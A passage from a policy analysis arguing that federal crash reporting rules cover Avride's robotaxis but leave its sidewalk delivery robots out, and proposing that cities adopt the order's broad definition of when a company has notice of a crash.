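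The federal crash reporting order covers Avride's robotaxis but not its delivery robots. By May 2026, its robotaxis were under federal investigation over crashes, and the details included whether a safety monitor had tried to intervene (Jones, 2026, *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*). That same week, one of Avride's delivery robots entered a crosswalk in Philadelphia against the signal and collided with a truck, which Avride didn't have to report under the order. If the Jersey City robot had been a robotaxi, Avride would have had to report its crash within five days of learning about it, and most of the report would have been public. News 12 covered the Jersey City crash more than six months after it happened.

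Extending the order to sidewalk robots would still leave gaps. It would cover Perez's fall and both bus shelters, but not the curb ramp in Pittsburgh, because nothing hit anything. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the burden on companies. It describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, and the reports don't include the miles needed to calculate an incident rate. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, but Congress wrote the definition of a motor vehicle, so the agency has limited room to include sidewalk robots on its own.

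States and cities can copy the useful parts of the federal order into their own rules without waiting for Congress. The most useful part may be the definition of "notice". Under the order, a company has to report a crash it learned about from any source, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. If a city permit used the same wording, an operator couldn't leave an injury out of its reports just because its robot hadn't detected it.
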